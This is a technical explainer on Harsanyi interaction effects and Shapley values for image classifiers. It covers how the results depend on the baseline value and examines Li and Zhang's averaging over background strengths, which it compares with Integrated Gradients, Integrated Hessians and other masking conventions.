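# Averaging interaction effects over background strengths to reduce dependence on the baseline value

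## Interaction effects and the baseline values they depend on

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring each part of the input for its contribution to that output. For an image classifier, the parts may be pixels or larger regions, and the output is usually the score of one class. Interaction methods score groups of parts for what they contribute beyond the separate contributions of their members.

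Both kinds of method compare the model's output on the full input with its outputs when some pieces are missing. A neural network cannot run on an image with missing pieces, so researchers replace them with a substitute, called the baseline value, and the scores then depend on that value. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, faced a version of this problem with photographs because the regions they wanted to score did not cover the whole picture. They varied the strength of the pixels outside those regions and averaged the scores.

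### Why masking needs a baseline value

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list of contributions relative to a baseline input. They justify the baseline by noting that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. In a cooperative game, the absence of a player is clearly defined because the player can simply not take part. The input of a network has no such unambiguous state of absence, as Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*. A black pixel, for example, still has a value that the network processes like any other.

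*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) formalizes the problem. A trained model is a function of all its features, and most models can't produce an output when some are missing. Studying removal therefore requires a different function, one that accepts any subset of the features and depends only on those. This function is usually required to agree with the original model when every feature is present, which fixes its value only on the complete input. To define it for smaller subsets, some methods train a separate model for each subset, others average the original model's output over a range of values for the withheld features, and the simplest replace those features with fixed default values.

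Masking here means inserting a fixed default, called the baseline value. The masking convention is the rule for choosing that value, such as always using zero or using the average over the dataset.

The substitute value can itself distort the output. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out regions unrelated to the tumour flips the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. The masking removed very little relevant information, so most of the change must come from the classifier's response to the black patches. Any output on a masked image may therefore reflect both the loss of what the mask covered and the classifier's response to what replaced it.

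### The interaction effect

Suppose someone has marked *n* regions on an image *x*: the eyes, the nose and so on. Each region is a "part", and the analysis treats it as one input variable, to keep or mask as a whole. Write *N* for the set of all parts. For any subset *T* of *N*, let *x*_T be the image that keeps the parts in *T* and masks the other parts with their baseline values, and let *v*(*x*_T) be the network's output on that image, a single number. (Li and Zhang use the log-odds of the correct class, log *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to it.) The interaction effect of a set of parts *S* is

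I(S) = Σ over T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T)

where |S| is the number of parts in *S*. An output enters with a plus sign when *T* has the same number of parts as *S*, or differs from it by an even number, and with a minus sign otherwise. Game theorists know the quantity as the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, who studied how coalitions of players divide what they earn together.

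Li and Zhang illustrate an interaction effect with a face, where *S* = {eyes, nose, mouth}. The effect I(S) is the amount that the three parts add to the score only when all of them appear, so masking any one removes it. I(S) combines eight outputs: the output with all three parts, minus the three outputs with two parts, plus the three with one part, minus the output with none.

Two imaginary classifiers show that the alternating signs isolate the joint effect of the three parts. The first gives a score of 5 if all three parts are visible and 0 otherwise, so I(S) = 5 for the trio and every smaller set has an effect of 0. The second gives one point for each visible part, regardless of the others. Its effect for the trio is 3 − (2 + 2 + 2) + (1 + 1 + 1) − 0 = 0, which is correct because the parts never act together.

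With two parts the calculation fits on four lines. Suppose a classifier produces these scores for "face":

| Parts kept | Output | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | I(∅) = 1 |
| nose | 2 | I({nose}) = 2 − 1 = 1 |
| mouth | 3 | I({mouth}) = 3 − 1 = 2 |
| nose and mouth | 7 | I({nose, mouth}) = 7 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 3 |

The nose-only and mouth-only outputs each include the 1 point that the classifier gives to a fully masked face. Subtracting both outputs removes that point twice, so the + 1 in the last line adds it back once. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) work through the same four-output case in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, using symbols instead of numbers.

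The four effects add up to 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7, the output on the unmasked image. This is completeness, and it holds for any number of parts:

v(x) = Σ over S ⊆ N of I(S)

The effects add up to the output on the full image because of how they are defined. Rearranging the definition gives I(S) as the output *v*(*x*_S) minus the effects of all smaller sets inside *S*, so each effect is the part of the output that the smaller sets' effects don't account for. The output on any masked image likewise equals the sum of the effects of the sets it still contains.

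This argument doesn't depend on anything specific to neural networks, so an untrained network or a table of random numbers would also satisfy completeness. Li and Zhang acknowledge that I(S) might be a mathematical transformation that guarantees the sum but represents nothing the network has learned. They therefore spend most of their paper on other tests, such as whether a few large effects account for most of the output and whether the same sets of parts matter across different images and networks.

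The effect of the empty set is *v*(*x*_∅), the output when every part is masked. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn leave it out of their completeness condition, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan do for attributions, so the scores add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline (in the example, 7 − 1 = 6). It is correct either to include the empty set or to leave it out, but if it is left out, the total changes with the baseline value.

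Under this definition, a full set of effects for *n* variables requires 2^n outputs, so researchers mark parts of an image to keep *n* small. On photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, Li and Zhang marked nine parts, including the forehead, each eye, each cheek and the hair. Nine parts require 512 masked images per photograph, which takes little compute. If every pixel were a variable, even a tiny picture would require too many masked images to compute.

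### From interaction effects to Shapley values

The best-known attribution score is the Shapley value, which also comes from cooperative game theory. A part's Shapley value is the average rise in the output when that part is added to the masked image, taken over all possible orders of adding the parts one at a time. In the example, the nose raises the output from 1 to 2 if it is added first and from 3 to 7 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The mouth's is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5.

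Interaction effects lead to the same numbers by a shorter road. Each effect is split equally among the parts in its set:

φ(i) = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of I(S ∪ {i}) / (|S| + 1)

The nose's share is its own effect of 1 plus half of the joint effect of 3, which makes 2.5 again. The mouth's share is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that Harsanyi had already noticed this equal split, and they think it can be crude. They consider a model that multiplies the hundredth power of one variable by another variable. When both variables are 2 above their baseline values, the Shapley value credits each with half of the result, although nearly all of the growth comes from the first.

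The split also loses information. Suppose a second classifier outputs 1, 3.5, 4.5 and 7 in the rows of the table above. Its Shapley values are still 2.5 and 3.5, but its joint effect is 7 − 3.5 − 4.5 + 1 = 0. The first classifier responds to the combination of nose and mouth, while the second only adds their separate effects. This difference appears in the interaction effects but not in the Shapley values. Interaction effects are also the finer units from which other scores can be built. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) links the Harsanyi dividend to the Shapley value and describes it as an elementary component of several other measures of interaction.

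Researchers often defend the Shapley value by citing the theorem that it is the only score satisfying a short list of reasonable conditions, including completeness. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that this uniqueness result is meaningless as a reason to trust any one Shapley value, because different ways of switching a feature off give very different values for the same model. "Meaningless" seems a little strong, since the theorem does settle how to divide up the model's outputs. But it takes the output for every subset of features as given, and those outputs depend on the masking convention. The same is true of the Harsanyi dividend, which has a fixed formula but takes inputs that depend on how features are masked.

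### One model, one input, two baseline values

How much can the choice matter? Ren, Zhou and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two input variables and computes

f(x) = w (x_p − 2)(x_q − 3)

where *w* is a constant. The input is x_p = 3 and x_q = 4, so the output is *w*. The second column below masks with the baseline values 2 and 3, and the third masks both variables with 1.

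| | Baseline values (2, 3) | Baseline values (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output, both masked | 0 | 2w |
| Output, only p kept | 0 | −2w |
| Output, only q kept | 0 | −w |
| Output, both kept | w | w |
| I(∅) | 0 | 2w |
| I({p}) | 0 | −4w |
| I({q}) | 0 | −3w |
| I({p, q}) | w | 6w |
| Shapley value of p | w/2 | −w |
| Shapley value of q | w/2 | 0 |

The model, the input and the final output are the same for both pairs of baseline values. With the second pair, however, the joint effect is six times as large, three effects that were zero become nonzero (including the empty set's), and the Shapley value of *p* changes sign. Baseline dependence means that an explanation changes in this way when only the baseline values change. Checking completeness does not reveal it, because both columns of effects add up to *w*.

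For this model, the joint effect equals w(x_p − b_p)(x_q − b_q), where b_p and b_q are the baseline values. The model's constants 2 and 3 cancel, so the joint effect depends only on *w* and on how far each input value is from its baseline. These distances are 1 and 1 in one case and 2 and 3 in the other, which accounts for the factor of six between the two joint effects.

Ren and colleagues regard the first column as correct and the second as a mistake. At x_p = 2 or x_q = 3, the product is zero whatever the other variable does, so those values switch the combination off and the explanation shrinks to a single effect. This is persuasive when the formula is known, but a trained network comes with no such formula, and the values that would switch its combinations off, if any exist, are unknown. Popular defaults do not obviously switch them off. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature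 attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zeros baseline can give counterintuitive scores because the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn allow that a model may have no baseline that represents absence, and they doubt that explanations of this type suit such a model.

### The pixels that belong to no part

In the examples so far, every piece of the input was a variable to keep or mask. In a CelebA photograph, however, the nine parts on the face leave out the wall behind it and anything else in the frame. The foreground is the set of pixels that the parts cover, and the background is the rest. The definition of *x*_T specifies what happens to each part in each masked image but not what happens to the background, where the network must also receive some value.

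Two simple ways to handle the background are to keep it in all the masked images or to replace it with its baseline value in all of them. They generally give different answers, and a property of the Harsanyi dividend gives the exact difference. If the whole background is treated as one extra part, *g*, the computed effect is I(S) when *g* is always masked and I(S) + I(S ∪ {g}) when *g* is always present. For example, if a classifier gives extra weight to a nose and a mouth when there is a shirt collar below them, the nose-and-mouth effect will be larger with the original background, and part of that effect will be due to the collar.

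Masking the background removes the collar's share, but it leaves a few facial features on a flat field. This image is unlike anything in the training data, so the result may be distorted in the way Sridhar and colleagues found in the brain scan. The result also depends on one more baseline value. Li and Zhang's method averages over keeping the background, masking it, and every mixture between the two. Whether that is an improvement depends on what should be in the background while a researcher measures interactions among the foreground parts, which the formula for I(S) does not specify.

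## Averaging over background strengths: the procedure of Li and Zhang

Li and Zhang describe the background step in a short appendix, B.4, of their ICML 2023 paper. They score only the foreground parts to keep the number of masked images manageable, but this leaves no rule for the other pixels. They introduced the averaging "to handle the uncovered regions in the background". They do not claim there that it makes the effects less dependent on the baseline value.

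Li and Zhang could have covered the background with extra parts, but each extra part doubles the number of masked images. Adding nine background parts, such as the wall and the shoulders, to a face with nine parts would raise the number from 512 to 2^18, or 262,144. Treating the whole background as a single tenth part would require only 1,024 images, but they don't discuss that option.

### Fading the background

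Li and Zhang first split the image *x* into its foreground x_fg and its background x_bg. They give the background a baseline value b_bg and blend the two:

x_bg(α) = α · x_bg + (1 − α) · b_bg

The background strength α runs from 0, where background pixels take their baseline values, to 1, where they keep their original values. For example, if a background pixel on a shirt has a brightness of 200 and a baseline value of 120, its brightness at α = 0.25 is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140. The same α applies to all background pixels.

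The next step is to compute the interaction effect in the usual way, with the background at that one strength in every masked image. The parts themselves never fade: each one is either kept or masked. The result is I_α(S), which has the same formula as I(S) but uses the outputs on images with the faded background. The averaged interaction effect is its mean over all strengths, each with equal weight:

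Ī(S) = ∫ from 0 to 1 of I_α(S) dα

Li and Zhang use the same symbol, I(S), for this average and for the plain effect. Their image results are therefore averages, even where the main text gives only the plain definition.

A toy classifier makes the difference between the average and its alternatives visible. Let *p* stand for the nose and *q* for the mouth, each with the value 1 when present and 0 when masked, and let *g* stand for the background, with the value α. The classifier computes

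f = p · q · (1 + g²)

so it responds only to a nose and a mouth together, and more strongly when there is a background around them. Three of the four masked images give an output of 0, and the fourth gives 1 + α², so the joint effect of nose and mouth at strength α is 1 + α².

| Treatment of the background | Joint effect of nose and mouth |
|---|---|
| Masked in all images (α = 0) | 1 |
| Faded by half in all images (α = 0.5) | 1.25 |
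| Averaged over all strengths | 1.33 |
| Mean of the two extremes | 1.5 |
| Original in all images (α = 1) | 2 |

The average differs from both shortcuts, using only the half-faded image and taking the mean of the two extremes, because the output curves upward as the background gets stronger. If the output rose in a straight line, all three values would be equal. A real network's output may vary in any way between the extremes, including rising and then falling, and averaging over the whole range accounts for this variation.

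### The algorithm and its cost

A computer can't evaluate every strength between 0 and 1, so in practice a finite number of strengths, *K*, takes the place of the integral. The calculation for one image then looks like this:

1. Mark the *n* parts, and treat every remaining pixel as background.
2. Choose baseline values for the parts and the background.
3. Choose *K* evenly spaced strengths, for example the midpoints α_k = (k − ½)/K for k = 1, …, K.
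4. At each strength, blend the background, build the 2^n masked images on top of it, and record the network's output on each.
5. Combine the outputs into I_α(S) for every set *S* of interest.
6. Add up the *K* values for each *S* and divide by *K*.

Steps 5 and 6 can be done in either order because I(S) only adds and subtracts outputs. Averaging each masked image's output over the strengths first and then applying the formula once gives exactly the same answer, and requires storing only 2^n running averages. For the same reason, the averaged effects of all the sets add up to the network's mean output over the background strengths.

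For *n* parts and *K* background strengths, the method runs the network K × 2^n times per image. With nine parts and ten strengths, one photograph takes 5,120 runs, and the 50 face photographs that Li and Zhang annotated would take 256,000 for each network. Doubling *K* or adding one part doubles the number of runs. The method doesn't use gradients (the derivatives of the output with respect to the input), so it works on any classifier that returns a score.

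Li and Zhang do not give *K* in either the appendix that defines the average or Appendix C, which contains their additional experiments. When *K* is small, the placement of the strengths matters. In the toy example, five midpoints (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) give an average effect of 1.33, which is correct to two decimals. Five strengths that include both extremes (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) give 1.375, and the series 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 gives 1.44. These errors shrink as *K* grows, but anyone who wants to reproduce a published effect closely needs to know the exact strengths used.

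Large sets of parts probably need more strengths than small ones, because their effects combine more outputs. In *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) calculate that if every output carries independent random noise with variance σ², the effect of a set of *s* parts has a variance of 2^s · σ². The noise variance for a set of nine parts is therefore 256 times that for a single part. Averaging over *K* strengths would divide the variance by *K* if the noise at different strengths were independent, but it probably isn't, since neighbouring strengths produce nearly the same picture.

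An experiment by Li and Zhang also supports this. They added adversarial noise, small pixel changes chosen to mislead the network, to images of handwritten digits. Their measure of how sensitive the effects were to this noise rose from 0.81 for single parts to 14.89 for sets of six. Background fading is a different disturbance, so these figures don't translate into a value for *K*. But they suggest that a grid fine enough for pairs may be too coarse for the largest sets, so a careful analyst would increase *K* until both kinds of effect stop changing.

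### The images and networks

The averaging applies only to Li and Zhang's image data. They also analysed tables of measurements and 3D point clouds, where they did not need it. The image experiments use three datasets, each with a yes-or-no task:

| Dataset | Task | Parts | Annotated images | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-eyeglasses | Find faces with eyeglasses | 9 | 50 | Dataset mean |
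| CUB-binary | Tell birds from patches of background | 8 | 20 | Dataset mean |
| MNIST-3 | Tell the digit 3 from other digits | 8–10 | 100 | Zero |

The eight bird parts are the head, neck, throat, wing, tail, leg, belly and breast. On all three datasets, the output is the log-odds of the correct class. For the faces, Li and Zhang trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-13, all with accuracies above 99.5%. For the birds, they used AlexNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, with accuracies of about 96%.

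The averaging has almost no effect on the MNIST digits. Their background pixels are black and have the value zero, which is also the baseline value, so the blend is the same at every strength. Only pieces of the digit that no part covers can fade. Any contribution the averaging makes to the paper's results therefore comes from the face and bird images.

For the bird task, Li and Zhang made the negative examples by cropping random patches of background from around the birds. A bird picture with all eight parts masked and the background at full strength is therefore close to what the network has learned to classify as "no bird", apart from the masked areas. The same picture with a fully faded background resembles neither class. The output on these masked pictures probably depends heavily on α. If so, the choice between a fixed background and an average could matter more for the birds than for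 the faces.

### What the experiments found

Li and Zhang first tested whether a few large effects account for most of the output. They count an effect as salient if its size is more than 5% of the largest effect in the same image. A typical input had about 20 to 80 salient effects, which is a small minority of the 512 possible sets when there are nine parts. The rest were close to zero.

Part of this sparsity comes from how Li and Zhang divide the output between two types of interaction. They also extract OR interactions, which appear when at least one part of a set is present, and they search for the division that leaves the fewest large effects. Chen and colleagues later tested how stable the search is by running it twice on the same language model and sentence, from different starting points. Among the 100 strongest effects of each type, only 11% to 21% of the sets were the same in both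 runs. That experiment used text, so the face results may be more stable, but a short list of salient effects may still be only one of several the search could have produced.

The same sets of parts also recurred across images. For this test, Li and Zhang raised the threshold from 5% to 10% of the largest effect and collected the sets most often salient within a category. A list of 30 to 100 sets usually covered more than 60% to 80% of the salient effects in an image. At the 5% threshold, the same coverage required 40 to 150 sets.

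They then compared pairs of networks trained on the same task. Between 50% and 95% of the salient effects in one network were also salient in the other, and the share rose as they restricted the comparison to stronger effects. For sets chosen at random, the overlap was usually below 5%. This is the most convincing result, because two networks with different starting weights or architectures would be unlikely to share so many salient effects if the sets of parts involved were arbitrary.

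Li and Zhang last tested whether an effect consistently favours one class. For each set, they took the images of one category where the set's effect was salient and calculated the share with the more common sign. This share is 1 if the effect always has the same sign and 0.5 if positive and negative effects are equally common. The average was usually above 0.8.

Li and Zhang also tried to make the effects fail by training networks on wrong labels or noisy inputs. The effects became less consistent and transferred less well between images. They also recoloured the bird dataset so that the birds were blue and the background patches red. Colour alone was then enough to solve the task, and the joint effects of several parts made up a much smaller share of the total strength. This is the closest they come to an experiment on backgrounds, but they varied the training images rather than how the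 analysis treats the background.

None of these results tests the averaging, because every comparison is between images, networks or training sets. The paper contains no version of the face or bird results with a fixed background. The averaging probably does not destroy the signal, since the averaged effects transfer between networks far better than chance, but a fixed background might have done as well or better. Repeating the transfer test with the original background, the masked background and the average would show whether it does. If the grid includes both extremes, this would take no further runs of the network, because the outputs for the two fixed backgrounds have already been recorded.

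One experiment in Appendix C avoids uncovered pixels in a different way. Li and Zhang used SLIC, an algorithm that divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and treated each patch as a variable. The patches cover the whole image, so in principle no pixels need to be left as background. The effects were still sparse, and the salient ones included combinations such as "two eyes" and "half face". Li and Zhang offer this as evidence that the results don't depend on hand-drawn parts. They do not compare the patch effects with averaged effects on the same photographs.

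### The step in later papers

Later work by the same group still scores a few foreground regions but seems largely to have dropped the averaging. Chen and colleagues instead selected 8 to 10 variables per input and left everything else "unchanged as background", which amounts to fixing α at 1. On digits, where they used eight patches of 3 × 3 pixels, this changes little, for the same reason that fading the background changes little. It changes more on text. In one of their tasks, the input is the first 30 or so words of a document, and ten of them serve as variables while the others stay in place. The effects are therefore measured only in the presence of those particular background words.

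The other papers are less explicit. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) describes eight regions sampled from the foreground of each digit, a baseline value of zero and all 256 resulting effects, but that description doesn't mention fading. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) follows Li and Zhang in annotating the digits and adds CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Its description of the annotation doesn't mention background strengths either. The researchers may still have followed the earlier procedure without describing it again.

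The question matters more for CIFAR-10 than for faces. The researchers divided each photograph into 64 patches and chose 12 at random from the 36 in the centre. The other 52 patches, about 81% of the picture, belong to no variable. Of these, 24 lie in the central area where the object usually is, so the "background" includes much of the object, such as a dog or a truck. Keeping, masking or fading this background could give quite different effects for the 12 chosen patches.

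### Integrated Gradients

Li and Zhang describe their averaging as similar to Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues. Integrated Gradients scores single features, such as pixels, using the gradient of the output, which is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly.

The gradient at the input alone can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays flat from there on. At the input x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the feature would get no credit, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline input x′ to the actual input x, and then multiplying by the distance that the feature has moved:

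φ_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. Its average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the full change in the output. With several features, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), as completeness requires. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change between the two ends. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough in practice.

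Integrated Gradients uses the point x′ + α(x − x′), which is the same blend as Li and Zhang's α · x + (1 − α) · x′, and both methods average over α from 0 to 1. But Integrated Gradients fades the whole image, while Li and Zhang fade only the background and switch the foreground parts on and off. Integrated Gradients also averages a derivative, whereas Li and Zhang take a plain mean of I_α(S), a finite difference between outputs on images that differ by whole parts.

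Following the logic of Integrated Gradients, one could instead integrate the derivative of I_α(S) from α = 0 to α = 1. This gives I_1(S) − I_0(S), the change in the effect between the masked and the original background, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for the toy classifier. This difference measures how much of the nose-and-mouth effect depends on the background, whereas Li and Zhang's value of 1.33 is the average effect over background strengths from masked to original.

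The meaning of "typical" depends on how the strengths are spaced. Suppose the background faded according to α² instead of α, which would put more of the steps near the baseline value. The path from masked to original would be the same, so any method that integrates derivatives along it would give the same scores, but the plain mean would change. In the toy example, the joint effect at each step would become 1 + α⁴, and its average would be 1.2 instead of 1.33. Weighting all values of α equally is therefore a choice that affects the result of Li and Zhang's procedure, and the comparison with Integrated Gradients does not justify it.

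A straight line is better justified in the original method than in the adaptation. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play identical roles in the model and have the same value as each other in the input and in the baseline. Li and Zhang's average does not score background pixels, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a uniform fade to, say, a gradually increasing blur.

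### Integrated Hessians

A closer relative in purpose, since it too measures interactions, is Integrated Hessians. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the observation that an Integrated Gradients score is itself a function of the input. They apply Integrated Gradients to that function, which shows how much feature *j* contributed to the importance of feature *i*. For two different features the result is

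Γ_ij(x) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) × ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ

where α and β both run from 0 to 1. The second derivative inside the integral is the rate at which the gradient for one feature changes as the other feature changes. Collecting these derivatives for all pairs of features gives a matrix called the Hessian. Each feature also has a score with itself, Γ_ii, for what remains of its importance after subtracting its interactions. All the scores together add up to f(x) − f(x′), as in Integrated Gradients.

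The preprint version, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), gives an example where interactions distinguish two inputs that single-feature scores do not. The model computes "exclusive or", so its output is high when exactly one of two features is on and low otherwise. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero at (0, 0) and at (1, 1), because the output at both inputs is the same as at the baseline. Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two inputs because, at (1, 1), it gives each feature a positive score with itself and the pair a negative interaction, which together sum to zero. The Harsanyi dividend gives a similar description, with effects of 1 for each feature alone and −2 for the pair.

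Integrated Hessians relies on second derivatives, which causes a practical problem that Li and Zhang's procedure doesn't have. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, x), so they are made of flat pieces on which the second derivative is zero. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the interactions, without retraining the network, and find that 50 to 300 steps are usually sufficient. Integrated Hessians also scores only pairs, so it gives no separate score for a trio such as eyes, nose and mouth. But it doesn't need the 2^n masked images and can handle inputs with many features.

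The three methods give quite different results on the toy classifier with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0). The pair scores in the last column include both orders, Γ_ij and Γ_ji.

| Score for | Average over background strengths | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 0 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Mouth | 0 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Background | no score | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nose and mouth | 1.33 | no score | 0.63 |
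| Nose and background | no score | no score | 0.25 |
| Mouth and background | no score | no score | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |

The two derivative methods distribute the whole output difference, f(1, 1, 1) − f(0, 0, 0) = 2, and give the background a share of it. Integrated Hessians also gives the nose and the mouth individual scores of 0.31 each, although neither has any effect without the other, while Li and Zhang's procedure correctly gives each a score of zero. But their procedure has no separate score for the background, and 0.33 of the 1.33 it assigns to the nose and mouth together comes only from the background being partly visible.

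## Choosing one baseline value well

If the background's baseline value stood for having no background, the 0.33 that a partly visible background adds in the toy classifier would be unwanted, because the effect at strength 0, which is 1, would already measure how much the nose and mouth add on their own. Likewise, if masking a nose put the network in the state that a missing nose should produce, every I(S) would have one correct value and nobody would need an average.

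Ren and colleagues defend this view in detail in their paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023. They extend the earlier two-variable example to a product of any length:

f(x) = w (x_1 − δ_1)(x_2 − δ_2) … (x_s − δ_s)

As before, using the constants δ as baseline values leaves a single effect. With *m* wrong baseline values, the same product can provably split into as many as 2^m effects, most of them for smaller sets of variables. For example, a product of five variables with three wrong values can produce up to eight effects: one for a pair, three for trios, three for sets of four and one for all five.

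They also describe the problem with a bird's head. Suppose a network adds E to its score when a forehead, eyes and a beak appear together. If the mask only blurs the forehead, the network may still add part of E, which then counts as an effect of the eyes and beak alone. Black patches over all three parts may instead form a dark line that the network treats as a new feature. A good baseline value has to remove the old effects without creating new ones.

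Averaging doesn't correct either error. In the earlier example with two pairs of baseline values, the mean of the two columns would be 3.5*w* for the joint effect, −2*w* for *p* and −1.5*w* for *q*. On Ren and colleagues' view, the correct values are *w* for the joint effect and zero for both *p* and *q*.

### Zero, and a black beetle

Zero is the usual baseline, and Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give one reason for this in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Most layers of a network multiply their inputs by weights, add a constant and apply a simple function. If the constants are zero and the functions pass through the origin, an all-zero input gives an output of exactly zero for every class. The output is often close to zero even when the constants are nonzero, so they consider zero reasonable, "although arbitrary". But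 this argument concerns an image in which every pixel is zero, and doesn't show that a patch of zeros in an otherwise normal photograph is neutral.

Suppose a photograph shows a black beetle on white paper, the wing cases are one of the parts, and black pixels have the value zero. Masking the wing cases with zeros leaves the image unchanged, so the classifier's output is the same with or without them, whichever other parts are masked. The terms of I(S) then cancel in pairs, and every effect that includes the wing cases is exactly zero. The classifier would appear to ignore the wing cases even if it relies on them heavily.

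Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found the same failure in a real network (*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, 2020). Integrated Gradients multiplies each score by the distance between the pixel and its baseline value, so with a black baseline it gave no importance to the black parts of a killer whale. A baseline of any single colour gives no importance to pixels of that colour, which is one reason to use a black and a white baseline together.

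Ancona and colleagues point out that any baseline value must be a possible input value, so nothing distinguishes a missing feature from a real one with that value. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) warns that in medical images this can make the score vanish in the regions where it should be largest. It proposes a stricter standard, "semantic missingness", under which the baseline is a plausible input that closely resembles the original but contains no evidence for the class. For a scan with a tumour, that would be something like the same scan with healthy tissue in place of the tumour.

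Zero also means different things in different data. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input, where a level of zero would be fatal. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) explains networks that solve physical equations. In its heat problem, zero means no heat, which is a sensible way to represent absence. In its model of fluid moving through porous material, zero permeability blocks the flow, so masking a cell stops fluid from passing through it. Even for the same images of digits, the meaning of zero depends on how researchers scale the pixels. Ancona and colleagues scaled MNIST from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, which makes zero a mid-grey, whereas in Li and Zhang's version zero is black.

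### The dataset mean and the blur

Using the dataset mean as the baseline replaces each masked pixel with its average over many images, on the assumption that an average value carries no information. This avoids extreme values, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the mean can still be highly atypical as an input. A flat grey patch is rare in photographs, and Ren and colleagues point out that its border may create new edges. If the dataset consists of aligned photographs of faces, with the eyes always in the same place, the pixel-by-pixel mean is itself a blurred face, so masking the eyes replaces them with average eyes.

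A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so the baseline value depends on the image. Using a blur assumes that the relevant information is in the fine detail. Ren and colleagues note that coarse shapes survive, and Sturmfels and colleagues add that pixels similar to their neighbours may get too little credit. Blurring also works badly for the beetle. In the middle of a wing case, all the neighbouring pixels are black, so the blurred value is black and masking changes little except at the edges. A much wider blur would solve this, but someone has to choose the width.

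Sturmfels and colleagues also try the opposite approach, replacing each pixel with the allowed value farthest from its own, so that no pixel can match its baseline value. But masking the whole image this way produces a white beetle on black paper, so the baseline image still shows a beetle.

### Sampling what could have been there

Conditional sampling gives up the fixed value. It keeps the visible parts, fills the gap with content that could plausibly appear beside them, and averages the network's output over many such fillings:

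v(x_T) = E[ f(x_T, X_rest) | x_T ]

Here X_rest stands for the random content of the masked parts. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, but it needs an accurate model of which images are likely. In 2017, Ancona and colleagues judged a version for image patches extremely slow and only marginally better than a fixed baseline. Image generators have improved enormously since then, so the accuracy of the fillings is probably less of an obstacle now. A variant that needs less computation ignores the visible parts and draws the filling from the whole dataset. This treats the parts as independent, so it may put one person's nose on another person's face.

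Better fillings don't remove every problem. If only the beetle's left wing case is masked, a good generator will use the right one to reconstruct it almost perfectly. The output then hardly changes and the measured effect is close to zero, although the classifier may depend heavily on both wing cases being visible. Conditional sampling measures what a part adds to the information in the rest of the picture, which can be the wrong quantity for someone who wants to know what the network does with the part.

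### Ren and colleagues' measure

To compare the conventions, Ren and colleagues measured how much interaction was left after masking. They divided 20 MNIST digits and 20 CIFAR-10 photographs into grids of 8 × 8 squares and masked random squares with each convention. They then computed

R = mean over images of [ Σ|I′(S)| − Σ|I_noise(S)| ] / Σ|I(S)|

where I′(S) is an effect in the masked image, I(S) an effect in the original, and I_noise(S) an effect in an image of pure random noise. The noise term allows for the small effects that any input produces. Effects that survive the masking raise R, and so do new effects that the masks create, so a low value is good.

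| Masking convention | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Dataset mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

Among the fixed conventions, the dataset mean is the best on digits and the worst on photographs. Li and Zhang used zero for their digits and the dataset mean for their faces and birds, each the worst choice in its column. Quanshi Zhang is an author of both papers. The comparison is loose because R comes from 40 images and from random squares instead of marked parts. Still, it does not support the baseline values used in the averaging experiments.

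R also has weaknesses. The effects among the unmasked squares of an image ought to survive masking, but R counts them as a failure. A mask so disruptive that the network no longer recognizes anything in the rest of the picture could therefore get a very good score.

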